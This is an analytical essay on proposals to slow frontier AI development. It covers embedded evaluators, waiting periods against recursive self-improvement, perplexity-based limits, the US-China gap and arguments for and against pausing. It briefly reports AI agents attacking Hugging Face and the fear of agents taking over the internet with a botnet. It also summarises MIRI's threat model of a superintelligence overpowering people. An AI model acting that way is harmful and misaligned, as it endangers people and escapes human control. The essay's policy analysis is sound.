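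The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and a plant that makes anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. After signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

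In these five cases, how much parties could gain by cheating and how easily they could hide it seem to have mattered more than the number of parties, though five selected cases can't establish a general rule. Germline editing involved many laboratories, but they had little to gain by cheating. The ban on biological weapons failed because one powerful state wanted the weapons and could hide its work.

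### How AI compares

Only a handful of American companies and a similar number of Chinese ones train AI models near the frontier, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest details. Tarun Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap with the United States.

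The losses from slowing down are a much bigger obstacle. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but a company that stops improving its AI has no comparable substitute to sell, and a state might lose a military advantage. Companies would lose less if everyone slowed down together, because customers couldn't switch to a faster-moving rival. Short delays may also cost less than executives fear. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced its six-week delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

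Cheating would be only partly visible. The largest data centres use about as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite images. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Better training methods also let companies reach the same capability with fewer chips each year, so a hidden project would become easier.

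The AI company employees who called for pacing in July acknowledged this problem, warning in their letter (reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) that the tools for deliberately pacing the whole frontier don't exist yet. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue between the United States and China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process that would draw on arms control between rivals who distrust each other. Such work can begin before anyone agrees to slow down, and there is good reason not to wait, since the first nuclear limits took 23 years.

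### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan in September had three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order if necessary:

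1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
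3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The later steps depend on the evaluators, since a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects embedded evaluators to check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". These evaluators could compare planned and actual training dates, but their reports would persuade rivals only if the company couldn't censor them.

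### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei went further and outlined a law for frontier companies, leaving out smaller ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
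3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or release models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that states could pass stricter laws and that complying with the federal law wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

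The waiting period is designed to limit recursive self-improvement. Suppose AI became able to build a better successor in 14 days. With no waiting period, a company could build 26 generations in a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 13, while a 90-day wait would allow three or four. The longer wait would limit the number of generations a year even if AI could do the research almost instantly, though it wouldn't limit how much better each one was.

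The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that a runaway process would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

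The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule, because many methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful. A company that decided for itself what counts as safety research would have a strong incentive to include such work. Even if the wait were strictly enforced, progress might still speed up a lot. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

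Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also cited by Common Dreams, argue that scientists can't yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, official approval could reassure the public about models that nobody understands. That is a serious objection to letting companies proceed after passing a test, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which doesn't require measuring danger precisely.

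It is also unclear how hard Anthropic would fight for such a law. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities, but whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains them will be better evidence of its commitment than the essay.

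### OpenAI's limit and how to measure it

OpenAI wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes that companies stop at an agreed level until they reach a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

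Pachocki would set the level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually appeared, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

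Perplexity is e raised to the power of this number. In an example from HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a model that narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI tests its models on company code that it keeps out of their training data. On this code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major changes between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability a model gives the correct token is 37% at 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69. These differences look small, and Pachocki admits nobody could have known in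 advance which abilities would appear at which score.

Perplexity still has a practical advantage over most tests, because a company can measure it during pretraining and stop at the limit instead of finding out what a model can do after finishing it.

Comparing companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte document equally well, with log-probabilities that add up to −250 for each. If one company's system splits the document into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 300, the first model has a log-perplexity of 1.00 and the second 0.83. Dividing by the number of bytes instead removes this difference. After conversion to bits, both models score about 0.36 bits per byte.

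Using bits per byte wouldn't remove the effect of training data. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do better on OpenAI's code than an equally capable model trained on more medical papers. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same data, using the same tokens, and it scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that other comparisons will need new test sets. But if every company had the test data, a dishonest one could train on it.

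A more serious weakness is that perplexity mostly measures pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the improvement came from later training, especially in reasoning. A company could therefore obey a perplexity limit and still make its models much more powerful, so a useful limit would need other tests as well.

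Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. By reaching 0.76, OpenAI would already have removed about 59% of the avoidable error left by GPT-3.5 if the floor were 0.60, but only 33% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring large leaps in intelligence, so a limit based on equal steps in the score could provide less protection as AI improved.

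### Would China overtake?

Many American officials oppose slowing down because they expect China to use the time to catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, argued that a slowdown would shrink the American lead over China less than people assume. It estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also adopt methods that American companies have tested, buy training data later at lower prices, or steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less new work to follow.

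The larger figure starts from computing power. IFP estimated that leading American companies have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past trends. It then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because distillation is only part of it.

These estimates suggest how much a limit on computing power might reduce the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months if the trend is steady. Halving the computing power of American companies would then shorten their lead by about three months. That is much less than half of 13 months, but nearly half of the present gap. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it therefore seems reasonable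 for a limit of that size.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies wait longer before releasing finished models. Chinese companies would then have to wait longer to copy them, so the gap between the two countries' models might stay the same or even widen. The rule would give people more time to test each model, but it wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement, because capabilities would keep growing inside American companies during the wait. It would also make unreleased models more valuable to steal.

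Some independent evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies depend heavily on following American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that better defences against distillation helped delay a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computers abroad. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they fit ChinaTalk's argument.

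These numbers are uncertain. IFP had little evidence on distillation at the largest scale, and relied partly on experiments with DeepSeek's much older R1 model. ChinaTalk's estimate that American companies are about two months further ahead than public releases suggest, because they keep their best models private for longer, is one writer's personal judgment. China appears to be closest to the United States in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. The gap could therefore be much smaller than the seven-month average in the area where a small gap would be most dangerous.

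Chinese developers might also change their methods if copying stopped working. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude might close the gap but would make it hard to overtake it. Cutting off Chinese companies could slow them for a year or two and then push them towards more original research.

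Widening the American lead might not make the United States more willing to slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that they keep finding new reasons to worry, such as China's larger electricity supply, even though electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Unless the government names a sufficient lead in advance, it can always postpone slowing down until the lead is larger.

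Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and mustn't slow down by more than their lead. Even a one-year delay would use up all of that lead or more, unless China also slowed down or had much less American progress to follow.

China has shown little enthusiasm for Amodei's version of cooperation. In TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responds that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. Chinese officials could reject a plan that keeps export controls but accept one that asks for equal sacrifices, as the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet tested this with a detailed offer.

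### The case against slowing down

If AI would save lives, delaying it would let people die. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. Suppose that AI-led medicine would save five million lives a year once it arrived. A two-year delay would then result in ten million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points. If it didn't lower the risk at all, those deaths would bring no benefit. The argument from lost benefits is therefore strongest against delays that people don't use to lower the risk.

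Rules could also give too much power to governments and large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who could block it. He expects the leading companies to write rules that keep out newcomers. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, and a common limit would give them time to catch up with the leaders. But if companies couldn't release their best models but could still use them internally, they would gain an advantage over everyone else. Outside evaluators could report abuses of that advantage but wouldn't remove it.

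Antitrust law limits what companies can agree to among themselves. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on technology that cleaned diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies hadn't fixed prices. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would have a better motive, but they would also be agreeing to limit competition in technology. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that companies respond together when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. A legal exemption, or a law requiring everyone to pause, would greatly reduce the companies' legal risk in doing so.

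If only one company slows down, it may lose its place to a less careful one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the day before Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next model, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and a pause shrinks that lead. But people who want an international pause disagree about whether companies should stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, while the blogger Scott Alexander prefers to concentrate on a global pause.

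Companies could also make up much of the lost time after a pause. If they stopped training for two years but kept buying chips, so that their computing power doubled each year, they would restart with four times as much. Capabilities might jump faster than safety researchers could follow. Limiting chips as well would reduce this problem. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, so his plan would need some other way to prevent a rush when companies passed each threshold.

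### The case that pacing is too little

MIRI thinks Amodei's approach badly underestimates the danger. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will probably pursue goals, and that current training methods will probably give it the wrong ones. Such a system would be able to overpower people and have reasons to do so. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

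On this view, slowing down isn't enough unless researchers first find much better methods. MIRI also expects AI to pass quickly through the human range. In Go, programs went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one in about a year. If AI improved that quickly at planning and science, people would have little time to study systems that were nearly dangerous, and what they had learned from weaker models might not apply to stronger ones. Amodei's hope that researchers can learn enough from current models depends on MIRI being wrong about this speed, or on the thresholds keeping AI near human level for longer.

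MIRI is much more certain of its conclusion than its evidence justifies. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and each step in MIRI's argument could be wrong. For example, better training might give AI goals close enough to people's, or researchers might find warning signs that also work for stronger systems. But MIRI doesn't need to be certain to make a good case for stopping. Even if the chance of extinction were only 10%, waiting for better methods would be reasonable unless the delay brought similar dangers.

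Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doesn't think people are within a year or two of confidently aligning superintelligence. He expects safety to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China clearly refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. The pause would use up some of the American lead, so the plan depends heavily on ChinaTalk being right that the lead wouldn't disappear quickly.

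Others want a law against superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban it permanently and to pause advanced AI until the country has comprehensive rules. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* proposes an international ban that would let other AI development continue. But companies often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a ban would have to stop them well before they reached superintelligence. Governments would then need to measure how close a model was, and would face the same problems as with capability thresholds and perplexity.

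Supporters of a ban also reject premise 4 in its strongest form. Even MIRI, which expects extinction if companies carry on as they are, says an aggressive enough policy could prevent it. Such a policy might have to last for decades. Controls on nuclear weapons have lasted that long partly because countries need large, conspicuous plants to make the material for a bomb. Frontier AI also needs large data centres today, but a ban would become much harder to enforce if better methods let developers train a superintelligence on a few thousand ordinary chips.
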